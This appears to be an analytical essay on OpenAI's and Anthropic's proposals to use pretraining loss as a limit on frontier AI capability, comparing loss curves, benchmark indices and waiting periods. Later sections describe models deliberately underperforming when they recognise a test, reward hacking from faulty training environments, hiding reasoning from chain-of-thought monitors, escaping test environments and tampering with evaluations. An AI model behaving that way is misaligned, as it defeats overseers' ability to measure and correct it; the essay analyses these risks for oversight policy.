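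The remaining problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong, because a programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no particular reason. If this floor is 0.60, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and a step from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. If the floor is 0.30, each step removes about an eighth. Equally spaced limits on the scale could therefore mark very unequal steps in capability.

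A limit also needs a specific value, and the loss gives little guidance on which to choose. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about OpenAI's chart, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026; earlier sections call Mowshowitz thezvi). The bank could derive a limit from the number of misinformed customers it would accept, but nobody can derive a loss limit of 0.70 without knowing what a model at that loss can do.

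Most early reactions were still favourable. Cotra, of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on. A colleague thought it much better than computation, because much of the recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently. Mowshowitz considered it useful but incomplete. He urged Anthropic either to publish its own figures or to explain what was wrong with the measure, and Anthropic did both within a week.

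### Comparing losses between companies

Each developer has its own way of cutting text into tokens, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.90 | 225 | 0.225 |
| Model B | 200 | 1.05 | 210 | 0.210 |

B has the higher loss per token but predicts the text better. Its tokens are longer, so each is harder to guess, but it has to guess fewer of them. B's total loss is 15 lower, so it gave the whole text a probability about three million times as high as A did. If developers agreed not to go below a loss of 1.00 per token, A would have to stop while B, the better predictor, could continue.

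Dividing the total by the number of bytes fixes this, because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokens. The same problem may also arise within one company. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for the new token system OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that system split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. GPT-4o would then be a clear improvement over GPT-4 instead of nearly level with it.

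Counting bytes doesn't make results on different texts comparable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may each have an advantage on their own company's code, because they have probably seen similar code in training. If each company reports a result on its own code, both can appear to be ahead. The choice between code and ordinary prose also matters. Pachocki notes that predicting code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

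Developers could instead let an outside body hold a secret text that none of them has trained on, and run every base model on it. The text would need to mix subjects and be recent enough that no lab had collected it. It would also need to be large. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits having little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

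For now, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, citing TechCrunch. Anthropic's figures have the same problem.

### When safeguards are due, and whether they work

Loss measures capability, so a model with a loss of 0.70 may be safe or dangerous. Developers can use the loss to decide when better safeguards are due, but they have to test the safeguards to find out whether they work.

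A 30 November post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, partly reflects this distinction. OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Perplexity and other evaluations would determine the thresholds. The criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

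This is a better structure than a limit alone, since it gives developers something to achieve besides waiting. But Altman and Brockman did not name the loss at which the first threshold applies or the monitorability score a developer would need to pass it. They also didn't say who would judge the result or how the judge would see each model's reasoning.

The post also proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The loss is a poor measure for setting such limits. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were worse at the task than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, models overtook people years ago, when most models couldn't yet do a clerk's job. OpenAI's description of perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" wrongly suggests that it can be used to compare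 models with people.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He called Pachocki's essay a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own losses in return. He also described the proposal more cautiously than Pachocki had. In his version, labs could "individually" use the measure and each adopt common limits. The wording may matter because companies that each choose the same limit run less legal risk than companies that agree on one.

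According to the values 机器之心 lists from Anthropic's charts, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between April and November 2026, it fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview to 0.225 for an unreleased model. The average monthly decline was more than twice as large in the second period.

Anthropic's loss figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan notes that each lab uses its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's scale and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well.

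### Progress that the loss misses

Kaplan considers the loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The best documented is the one Pachocki had conceded, that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives these figures:

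| Model | Pretraining loss, on the developer's own scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores differ by more than ten points.

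This is strong evidence against relying on the loss alone, though neither Pachocki nor Altman had proposed doing that. The evidence is also a few years old, from when developers were learning to train reasoning models. The loss seems to track capability better among Anthropic's recent models. For seven of them, from Claude Fable 5 to the unreleased model of November 2026, ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by AECI, except that one neighbouring pair is reversed. The loss may track capability well only when a developer gives all its models similar reinforcement learning.

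The relation between loss and the Epoch index has also been unstable at OpenAI. METR found that the company's loss had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index.

AECI is not a neutral measure either. According to *Epoch AI*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Another page of the digest, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make a model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their publicly available form, so Claude Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra (179.4 to 176.4) is weak evidence that it is the stronger model.

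The size of a difference on such an index is also partly a matter of convention. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index with IQ, on which going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A limit on AECI would still have applied to o3 before GPT-4.5, but developers would have to agree on the benchmarks and let an outsider run them.

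### Making a model look worse

Developers normally have a reason to make their scores look better than they should. Under a limit on capability, a developer near the limit benefits from a worse score instead. Kaplan objects that a developer can worsen its model's loss with almost no downside, since customers never see the loss.

One method involves the *learning rate*, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. Developers usually lower it near the end of pretraining, and the loss then falls noticeably. Suppose the limit is 0.70. A developer could measure a loss of 0.72 while the learning rate is still high, report that its model is within the limit, and lower the rate during the next stage of training. 机器之心 lists other methods from Kaplan's post, such as adding a second training objective or letting the format of the test text differ from what the model is used to. These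 methods need not make the finished model weaker.

Kaplan argues that a score for the finished model is harder to fake, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie. This is mostly right for released models but less convincing for internal ones, which a limit most needs to cover. A developer could test an internal model with less reasoning time or worse tools than its own engineers use. The model might also do badly on purpose if it recognised the test.

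Both measures therefore need an outside assessor who chooses the settings. To measure the loss, the assessor should test the exact version of the model that goes into reinforcement learning, and repeat the test afterwards if the developer has kept training it to predict text.

### Whether a limit would make models less safe

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who can't improve pretraining may instead take a smaller base model and apply much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments with automatic rewards. If one of them accidentally rewards cheating, intensive training will strengthen the habit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

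As evidence, he published the results of automated alignment audits for four models that had gone through the same round of later training. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from the smallest base model to the largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it only weakly supports his conclusion. Claude Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may explain part of its lower score. The four models differ in the strength of their base models, but his argument also depends on the effect of extra reinforcement learning. A better experiment would train two models to the same final capability, one mainly through pretraining and the other mainly through reinforcement learning, and then audit both.

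OpenAI, however, worries that stronger base models need to write out less of their reasoning. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its chain of thought, when asked to, better than earlier models could. He replies that developers can make the monitoring models stronger too. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists escapes from a test environment and tampering with evaluations as misconduct that such monitors could track.

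The disagreement is mainly about whether the danger from hidden reasoning in strong base models grows faster than the danger from bad habits learned through heavy reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a test that settles it. A stronger monitor can't read reasoning the model never writes down, but it may still catch the harmful action that follows. Kaplan's reply is therefore more convincing for conspicuous acts like a break-in than for a plan that unfolds over weeks.

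### Kaplan's counter-proposal

Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research, including how far people remain involved. The embedded assessors that both companies have promised would test unreleased models. Developers would also wait for some time before using a new model to build its successor.

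The waiting period is the easiest part to compare between companies because every lab measures days the same way. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier developer. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic exempts safety research from its own wait and itself decides what counts as safety research. An assessor could settle individual cases by reading the logs of what the model worked on. But a developer could still wait 60 days without testing anything.

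Pachocki's measure and Kaplan's additions can be combined fairly easily. A common rule could apply to any model that crosses either of two limits, one on its loss per byte on a secret shared text and one on its benchmark score after training. If the limits were well placed, the rule would cover both GPT-4.5 and o3. The developer could not use such a model for AI research until the developer's monitor had caught at least 380 of 400 disguised sabotage attempts made by an outside laboratory, while flagging no more than 1% of honest work.

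The numbers in this rule are invented, and developers would argue about each of them. A company whose model is just below a limit would want the limit raised, while a competitor six months behind would lose nothing if it were set low. Google, the other company in September's discussions about a standards body, would also have to take part. When Anthropic published its curve, people were already asking Google to publish one too.
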